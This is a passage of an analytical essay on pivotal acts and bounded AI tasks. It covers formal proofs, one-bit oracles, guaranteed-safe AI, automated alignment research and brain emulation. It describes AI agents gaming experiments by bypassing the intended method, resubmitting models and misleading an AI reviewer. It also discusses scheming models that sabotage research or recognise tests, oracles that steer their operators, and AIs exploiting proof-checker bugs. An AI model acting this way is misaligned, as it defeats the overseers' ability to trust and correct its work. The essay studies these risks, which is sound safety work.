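Earlier supporters of pivotal acts changed their minds mostly because they stopped believing that anyone could align the necessary AI, not because they accepted Critch's or Christiano's objections. One long-standing defender wrote that he no longer thinks AI-enabled pivotal acts are the best approach and now prefers international bans, together with research to make people better able to handle dangerous technology. When someone suggested keeping less consensual options in reserve, he replied that by the time an agreement had clearly failed, it would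 probably be too late to prepare them.

The two sides' positions on hardware have nevertheless become similar. If governments will not impose a halt now, Bourgon wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. This closely resembles the emergency power that Critch wanted humanity to have and Yudkowsky had dismissed as a fairy tale.

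Some people still call an international ban on AI a pivotal act. A commenter under Wei Dai's post, who has spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, says MIRI is still working on a pivotal act in this form. The term is reasonable by Arbital's definition if the ban is effective, but a ban needs no AGI, and its success depends on many governments continuing to cooperate.

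In May, MIRI (2026) still considered catastrophe the most likely result if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods. Its researchers have drafted an agreement to prevent that (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

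## Proving theorems that a machine can check

Theorem proving is probably the easiest task to bound. The AI only has to send text to another program, whereas destroying the world's GPUs would require it to act all over the Earth. Every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a proof checker, a program that needs no mathematical insight, can confirm that the whole proof is valid. The operators don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, and nothing except the proof has to leave the computer.

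The operators still have to limit the search for a proof, because a checker controls only which results people accept, not how the AI gets them. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an old thought experiment, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an AI to prove a famous hypothesis about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it search, killing everyone in the process. Its proof might still be correct, in which case a checker would accept it.

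### An oracle with one-bit answers

An AI that only answers questions is often called an oracle. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue in which Alice proposes safer and safer oracles and Bob finds ways for each one to do harm. Alice would seal the oracle in a chamber on the Moon, run it inside three layers of simulation and let it send only a few bits. She wants to ask it which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that a hostile oracle could pick the policy more likely to lead to another hostile AI.

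Alice's last design leaves the oracle much less to choose. People pick a theorem in advance, and the oracle looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. It passes the proof to a verifier that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so people can learn that the theorem is provable but never see the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

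Bob says that the oracle is, unfortunately, now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she says the oracle could advance mathematics by more than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need without also knowing whether it is true. If the oracle had always existed, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. An oracle that suggested theorems would help them more, but it could also use its suggestions to influence the design of future AIs.

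Nobody at MIRI knew of a theorem whose proof would save the world. If somebody had thought of one, MIRI would have made the oracle a research priority.

Even the one-bit oracle has some freedom, because it can pretend to fail. If it can prove all 20 theorems on a list, it can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of success and failure. If operators used the results to decide what to do next, the oracle would have some influence over their plans.

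### Ngo's question about mathematics

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and that if a pivotal act needed only proofs, which the AI would not have to explain to people, that approach would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue".

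He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. Developers would then have a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. They could try to build a "shallow mind" that practised against itself and memorised a huge number of simple proof patterns. It would make up for its lack of deep understanding with a very wide memory and a very deep search.

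Human mathematicians pursue goals, such as proving smaller theorems on the way to a larger one. Yudkowsky thought a shallow prover would need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. That program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

Ngo was thinking of an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and he hoped that something similar could help with alignment. Yudkowsky saw no significant overlap between that job and proving the ABC conjecture without thinking too deeply about it. Unlike the real plans, the scenario with the imaginary aliens includes a reason why the world becomes safe once the proof exists.

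### The proofs of late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Those locations determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can check. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

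The checking resembled Alice's design. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files, and one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Its checks used an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. People therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version, which Alpöge has not published, is about 60,000 pages long.

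This was one of many results. OpenAI had announced solutions to hundreds of open problems on a single day in October, 706 by Williams's count and 722 according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). In September the company had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and is a Millennium problem like the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

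Only six months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time settled a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Even after the autumn's results, many people did not expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

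AI has now proved the theorem that Alice wanted to ask about. As Bob expected, the acute risk period continues, because none of these proofs gives anyone a way to stop a careless developer.

### What the proofs say about safe provers

Ngo can point out that AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics and everyone is still alive, but the AI was Claude, a general model that also writes software and works as an agent, not a narrow prover. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Nobody has shown that a shallow prover could have done the same.

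Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People had long named such a proof as a warning sign for dangerously advanced AI, and forecasters had expected one in about 2035. He thinks the methods behind it will work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not yet enriched enough for weapons, though the same process may soon produce uranium that is.

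Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Snider considers it lucky for safety that superhuman research arrived before AI could act with broad autonomy in the real world. Claude worked hard on the problem, and there were no reports of it hacking into other people's systems to look for a solution. One commenter asked how this kind of research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of robots.

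Claude's good behaviour is some evidence for Snider's view, but a checker makes it unusually easy to behave well in mathematics. An AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof unless it can also fool the checker. That possibility became a worry in 2026, when AI models turned out to be good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. That is reassuring about mathematics, but most other work has no checker that can reject every wrong answer.

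Williams says the ability to prove such theorems might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. In that case, general training has produced something closer to a safe specialist than Yudkowsky fears. If Yudkowsky is right, developers can't use present methods to get this level of mathematical ability without also getting much of the ability to improve AI.

### Turning proofs into money and influence

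A prover might help indirectly. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a post from 2022, proposes using one to earn at least 100 billion dollars in fields such as finance, computer science and nuclear energy. The money would pay for a private or multinational intelligence agency to watch for dangerous AGI research. The agency would also use the prover to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown security flaws, and it would persuade governments to support an international ban.

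The money would probably be enough. The post puts the US National Security Agency's budget at 10 billion dollars a year, so 100 billion would fund an agency of that size for ten years. But the post's author admitted spending much less time on the last step, stopping the research, which is the only one that would end the acute risk period. A commenter said that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The author agreed, and added that a very rich backer could fund the second without waiting for a mathematical AI.

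The plan also shows that proofs can be harmful. A checker can verify that a method for breaking a code works, but not that publishing it is a good idea. An agency that broke everyone's encryption would also find it harder to win the trust of the governments whose support it needed.

### Getting whole designs out of the box

With a one-bit oracle, engineers could learn that a useful machine is possible without learning how to build it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, also from 2022, suggests a way to extract the design. The engineers write down exactly what the machine must do, then ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether any design shorter than a million bits meets the requirements, and whether one begins with 0. Finding the length of the shortest design takes about 20 questions, and finding each of its bits takes one more.

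The engineers always ask for the shortest design, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Only one design fits that description, so the AI can't substitute one that contains a trap.

The engineers also need proof when the answer is no, and a proof that no suitable design exists may be impossibly long. The post's solution is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The verifier uses random numbers that the prover can't see, so a prover that lies will almost certainly get caught. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that this works for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time.

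The post suggests asking for a design for nanotechnology, which could then destroy the world's GPUs. It also says that the AI might refuse to answer some questions to steer people towards others, a potentially fatal problem, and that playing the prover's part might take too much computing power. But the main obstacle, according to the post, is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people want to ask.

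For example, a specification might require a machine to take apart any GPU it touches. A machine that also takes apart pacemakers would meet that specification. The alphabetical rule keeps the AI from choosing a harmful design on purpose, but the first design on the list could still be harmful by accident. To prevent that, the engineers would have to write down everything the machine must leave alone, and describe the world well enough for a computer to check that the machine would leave those things alone.

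### Guarantees about the physical world

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to write such descriptions. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely and define "guardrails" that limit what may happen in them. An AI would have to prove that each action it recommended was safe. Because checking a proof takes little computation, people could use AIs they neither understood nor trusted.

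*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and others, divides the approach into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple pursued the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's research agency ARIA.

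A simple inequality shows how much such a proof can promise. Suppose that it limits the chance of violating the specification to ε, according to the model. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes about the chance of any outcome, and let η be the chance of some harm that the specification does not mention. Then

actual chance of harm ≤ ε + δ + η

Suppose ε is one in a billion but δ and η are each 1 percent. Then the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most about 2 percent. A better prover alone can lower ε but not δ or η. A hostile AI would also look for plans that exploit the model's errors, so testing the model on ordinary plans might make δ look much smaller than it is.

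The dramatic recent progress has been in proofs. AI can now write 17 million lines of proof, and a computer can check them in half an hour. In pure mathematics there is no physical world to model, so δ disappears, but people still have to state the theorem correctly. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* says that the correctness of the statement is the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a community library of mathematics written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

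Software can come close to this standard. After the bugs of 2026, Breitner built a proof checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem. The specification is short because it concerns only what the program accepts. Verified software of this kind could also make computers harder to attack.

The physical world is much harder to specify. Engineers might prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but an AI could design a new virus that isn't on the list. The engineers would need to prove that the machine will never make anything able to cause a pandemic. That would require an accurate mathematical model of how an unknown virus behaves in human bodies and spreads between them, which no biologist has.

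One supporter suggested starting with machine-checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. This seems a sensible first step, but those rules were written for trained staff, who can notice problems that no rule mentions. The supporter agreed that the rules would need extending as AI became more powerful. An AI could help write the new rules, but people would then have to read them for hidden gaps, which raises Bob's worry again about an oracle that suggests its own theorems.

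A bounded task in a simple, well-understood setting might avoid most of these difficulties. For instance, an AI that controlled the valves in a chemical plant could use physics that engineers already trust to prove that the pressure would stay below a limit. That would make the plant safer, but it wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from running its AI without proofs. To prevent that, somebody would have to make proof checks compulsory on every powerful computer, including those whose owners didn't want them.

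## Doing alignment research

Solving the alignment problem, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis, might stop a careless developer. Many researchers therefore hope to have early AGI work out how to make stronger AI safe. People would then only have to build an assistant they could trust with research, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

The solution would also have to be cheap and effective enough for careless projects to adopt it. Otherwise, somebody would still need a way to deal with those projects.

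### The research loop

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a series of agents. Developers start with Agent 0 and confirm that it is not scheming, that is, secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Many copies of it then work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, Agent 1 joins the research on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

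Each round has roughly five steps, and all of them can fail:

1. An agent proposes an idea, such as a way to train models to admit what they don't know. It may choose a problem because it is easy to measure, and neglect a more dangerous one.
2. The agent tests the idea on a small model. The method may stop working on a larger model, or the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.
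3. People and other AI systems check the result. They may miss a mistake, particularly one that makes the result look good.
4. Developers use the method to build a stronger assistant and decide whether it is safe. They may decide wrongly even if every experiment was sound.
5. The new assistant starts on its successor. If it is scheming, it can sabotage the research from then on.

The agents may also find no solution. That would be disappointing, but the developers would know and could stop. It would be much worse if the developers believed they had succeeded when they hadn't.

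Small risks add up over many rounds. If developers have a 2 percent chance of approving a dangerous successor in each round, their chance of getting through 20 rounds without approving one is about 67 percent (0.98²⁰). To raise that to 98 percent, they would have to reduce the risk per round to about 0.1 percent.

### Ngo's suggestion and Yudkowsky's replies

Early in their 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested discussing a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would take extreme levels of alignment, and that developers who could do it should do some other pivotal act first. He would rather use a superintelligence to engineer tiny machines than to solve alignment, because solving alignment would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that knows how to shape another AI's goals could give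 its successor goals that nobody approved, and one that understands people very well could manipulate its operators.

Ngo thought alignment research might be safer than it sounded, since it consists of solving intellectual problems rather than achieving things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that everything an AI outputs affects the world. He thought the danger came from having a powerful mind think about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find once it understands the subject.

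Yudkowsky was blunter two months later, when Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, drafted a summary of the conversation. He wrote that people who want a system weak enough to be safe, but able to do work powerful enough to save the world, are nearly always asking for "nonwet water", and that using AI to do alignment research was an extreme case.

Yudkowsky also complained that "AI helping with alignment" can mean three things. The AI might hand over a textbook on building a safe superintelligence, but an AI clever enough to do that could kill everyone. It might help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. If better literature reviews could save the world, he said, people should already be spending 50 million dollars on them. Or it might help researchers use training tricks to translate the inside of a neural network into human language. He had always expected people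 to try that, but did not expect it to be enough. If it worked, they would have better evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but they would not know how to build one that wasn't.

Shah was referring to the training tricks and was more hopeful about them. He thought many imperfect methods could each raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly, perhaps far enough that AI could do something pivotal before reaching that level.

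Yudkowsky's three meanings leave out a lot of competent, ordinary research. Ten thousand agents running sensible experiments would do much more than review the literature, though none of them could write the textbook. Whether their combined work would solve alignment depends on how well people can tell good results from bad ones.

### Checking a plan that nobody could have made

In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AI output can both save the world and be made safe to use by human checking. If people can't already do a pivotal act, the AI's plan for one must rely on something they don't know, even if only that this series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't predict everything the plan will do. He argues that they could only do so if the AI were much weaker than people in that subject.

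Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field of practical research and development. He adds that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on this.

Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky wants people to foresee all of a plan's effects, whereas Christiano only needs them to tell a good proposal from a bad one. A doctor who could never have invented a drug, and doesn't know how it works, can still run a trial that shows whether patients recover. But a drug trial puts a limited number of patients at risk. If the only real trial of a superintelligence is to release it, people need a way to evaluate it that works before release.

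The check also has to be very good if most ideas are bad. Yudkowsky once put the usual share of clever ideas that work at 5 percent. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work, and reviewers accept 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. They will accept 45 good ideas and 95 bad ones, so only 32 percent of what they accept will work. Producing 100,000 ideas would not change that share, but it would rise to 83 percent if the reviewers accepted only 1 percent of the bad ideas.

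#### A result that is easy to check

Suppose an agent claims to have a training method that stops a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs. A reviewer can write new factual questions, confidently tell the model a wrong answer to each, and count how often it gives in before and after the training. The reviewer should also include some users who are right, in case the model has learned to contradict everybody. The reviewer can do this in an afternoon without understanding the method, and will find out if it works only on the agent's own questions.

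#### An error that stays hidden

Suppose the agent claims that a new model is not scheming. The agent has written thousands of situations in which the model could secretly disobey, and the model behaved well in all of them. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the agent has saved the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model can see the file name.

A person would probably notice the file name. But models can recognise who wrote a text from subtler clues, so the new model might tell from the style alone that another AI wrote the situation as a test. If the reviewer repeats the experiment, the model will do just as well, and new situations from the same agent will contain the same clue. The reviewer needs to know what the model does when it really believes it could get away with serious harm, and there is no safe way to arrange that.

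More evidence may not help if it all depends on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers conclude that the model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong may be about 5 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

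Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, even if no agent is scheming. When developers train an agent on people's approval, they remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the others. Scientists usually correct shared mistakes, as physicists did when they gave up the ether, but they do so by trying things and seeing them fail, and researchers may not survive the failure that would correct a mistake about superintelligence.

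Christiano is therefore right about a large part of alignment research, but Yudkowsky's worry applies best to the decision at the end of each round, and everyone's safety depends on that decision.

### Carlsmith's plan to automate the checkable work first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith aims for what Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP, and if they would have failed, the MVP might still succeed.

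Carlsmith expects somebody to have an AI able to do the necessary alignment research before anyone loses control, since an AI that took over would eventually have to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting the AI to use that ability safely. He names three main obstacles: people may be unable to evaluate the work, the AI may be scheming, or the developers may not put in enough time and effort.

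On evaluation, he sorts research by how people judge it:

- In "number go up" research, they look at whether a score has improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy.

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy. A lot of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes identifying new threats and making the overall case that a system is safe.

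He proposes automating the experiments first and using them to improve the checking methods. For example, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with its help. They could have two AIs argue for opposite answers and measure how often a judge who knows little about the subject picks the right one. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones whose answers the researchers know, to estimate how well it will do on problems whose answers nobody can check.

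Carlsmith thinks people can probably build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, but he assumes that a safe superintelligence will need such advances. The weak point is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well an ability carries over to a task without being able to judge performance on that task. They also doubt that existing forms of AI debate can combine many uncertain findings that share assumptions.

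Scheming makes it harder to get alignment research from AIs, because a scheming AI could sabotage its research, or hold back good ideas and pretend that it had none. Carlsmith hopes that the early AIs doing this research won't scheme, or that people will be able to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, people might get useful work out of an AI that is scheming, which he says should scare us. They would have to check the work itself well enough to catch deliberate sabotage, so he is more hopeful about doing this with experiments than with conceptual research.

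A lack of resources could also limit an AI's alignment research. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. Even developers who have an alignment MVP may give it too little computing power, or have only weeks to use it while other AIs rapidly advance capabilities.

### Experiments in automated alignment research

Anthropic has tried the first steps of the loop. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles the supervision of a superhuman AI. A weak model teaches a strong one, and the researcher tries to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

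(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The methods did not always carry over to new settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and that the second-best made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

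The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether programs worked but ran them instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not anticipated all the tricks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. An agent could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and each run lasted at most 48 hours. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

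The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is tilted towards the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the winning method was the best of about 150.

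The experiment most relevant to the loop used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet's solution needed only about 2,400 examples, so other developers could do something similar. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults that researchers knew to look for.

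Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheats became a winning method, although the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

Each run was a good example of a bounded task, with a time limit, one chip per attempt and a score that the agent could not easily change. The whole loop is much less bounded because it has no fixed end and somebody has to keep deciding which faults to study next.

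### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers about AI. It had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

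The agent did all the engineering without help. It proposed ideas much like the authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of its budget for AI use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the agent had also asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. This somewhat supports Christiano, since the AI reviewers could recognise bad research even though the agent could not produce good research. Finding deliberate tricks may be harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026)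 tested whether research agents can locate cheating, and they did not do it well enough. It also found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas.

Success at short tasks does not guarantee success at a whole project. Suppose a project requires ten short tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently. An agent that completes half of such tasks will finish the project about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that completes a quarter will finish it about once in a million. So agents can improve very quickly at long projects and still need people to step in on nearly every project.

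### Whether capability research gains more

The same agents can work on making AI more powerful. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder also reported that, according to Anthropic, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction in its work with Claude. In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and called for companies to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

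Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research because it has more scores to improve. Developers train a model, test it, change something and try again. A bad idea from an agent wastes a training run, but one in a safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues expect the gap to grow because the worst faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so experiments on them will be slow.

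Carlsmith notes, however, that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Companies also want AI they can trust with work that is hard to judge, so they will pay for some of the necessary research anyway.

A standard formula for partly automated work shows why these advantages may not be enough. If agents can do a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

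1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose that alignment and dangerous capabilities would each take people five years, and that agents work ten times as fast. If agents can do 90 percent of the capability research, it will take about 11 months. If they can do only half of the alignment research, it will take two years and nine months. Even an unlimited number of agents could not finish the alignment research in less than two and a half years, because people would still have to do the other half. In this example, for alignment to keep pace, developers would have to slow capability research to about a third of its new speed, or learn to check the alignment work they can't yet hand over to agents.

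## Building brain emulations and enhancing human researchers

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. It is an attractive task for an early AGI because the AI only has to deliver the technology, and people the operators already trust can then do the dangerous thinking about how to build a safe superintelligence.

Emulation would also speed up the part of alignment research that agents can't yet take over. In the earlier example, alignment took two years and nine months, mainly because people had to do half the work at their old speed. If they thought five times as fast, alignment would take nine months.

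### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's entry on pivotal acts describes a hypothetical genie whose makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. It can still build molecular machines and understand an instruction to make a device that scans human brains and emulates them very fast with as little error as possible. The operators use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

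In one calendar year, each of the fifty researchers would have 10,000 years to think, for a total of 500,000 researcher-years. A century of work would take less than four days. If a competitor were 93 days behind, as the best open-weight model was in December 2026, each researcher would have about 2,500 years before it caught up.

The copying would not end the acute risk period, because the researchers might still fail and careless developers might ignore their solution, but it would greatly improve the odds. Very little risk would build up outside while the researchers work, since four days at 10 percent a year add only about 0.1 percent. The entry, as quoted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, also contrasts emulation with a theorem prover. The prover adds to a large body of mathematics to which many other people are contributing, whereas these would be the only emulated researchers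 in the world.

Faster thinking helps less when researchers have to wait for experiments. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room that gives the people inside it extra time, and finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because of such waits. Its author thinks emulations would avoid most of the room's disadvantages. But to researchers emulated at 10,000 times normal speed, a 30-minute training run would feel like nearly seven months. The speedup would help most with conceptual work, which is also the part of alignment research that Carlsmith finds hardest to hand over to AI.

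### Emulated experts as monitors

Rob Bensinger suggested a different use for emulations in a reply to Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would monitor the world's AI projects and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. Bensinger preferred this to melting every GPU because it would destroy less property and, more importantly, because aligning an AI to do it might be easier.

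Using emulations has another advantage over machines that hunt for GPUs. Enforcement would have to continue indefinitely, but people would do it, so the AGI's task would end once the emulations were running. However, Bensinger did not explain how the copies would see inside a secret laboratory, or what they would do if it refused to stop. Thinking quickly would not give them access to the laboratory or authority over it. If they got in by hacking, other laboratories would have the same reasons to fear them that Critch described.

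### From a preserved brain to a running copy

The work has roughly four stages, and present AI helps with some much more than others.

**Preserving and scanning.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue to about twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can make out the synapses, the connections between neurons. Both methods destroy the brain. For a human brain, the main remaining problem is scale. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo, estimates that scanning one in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

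To map a brain's wiring, software traces each neuron through millions of images, and people correct its mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, cuts this proofreading about 80-fold. Tracing neurons is a bounded task that a narrow AI can already do, and such an AI appears harmless because it only turns images into traced neurons.

**Modelling the cells.** This stage needs new science. The map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, which is how a brain learns. Finding out would require looking at the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods sharp enough to show synapses in detail destroy them. Electron microscopes also show little of the chemistry. A participant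 in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan by David Dalrymple, considers labelling the proteins in cell membranes the main obstacle.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't. The field has no standard tests of how faithful a model is.

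The validation stage is difficult for Arbital's genie because it has to get the device right without running whole human brains as tests. It could practise on mice, but a copied mouse that remembers a maze doesn't show that a copied researcher will keep her judgement. The researcher also can't compare herself with the copy, because the scan kills her.

### The state of the field in 2026

The largest brain map so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which have 166,700 neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes the map as one of several projects, with others under way on fish and mice. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000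 times as many as the fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and by 2025 people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

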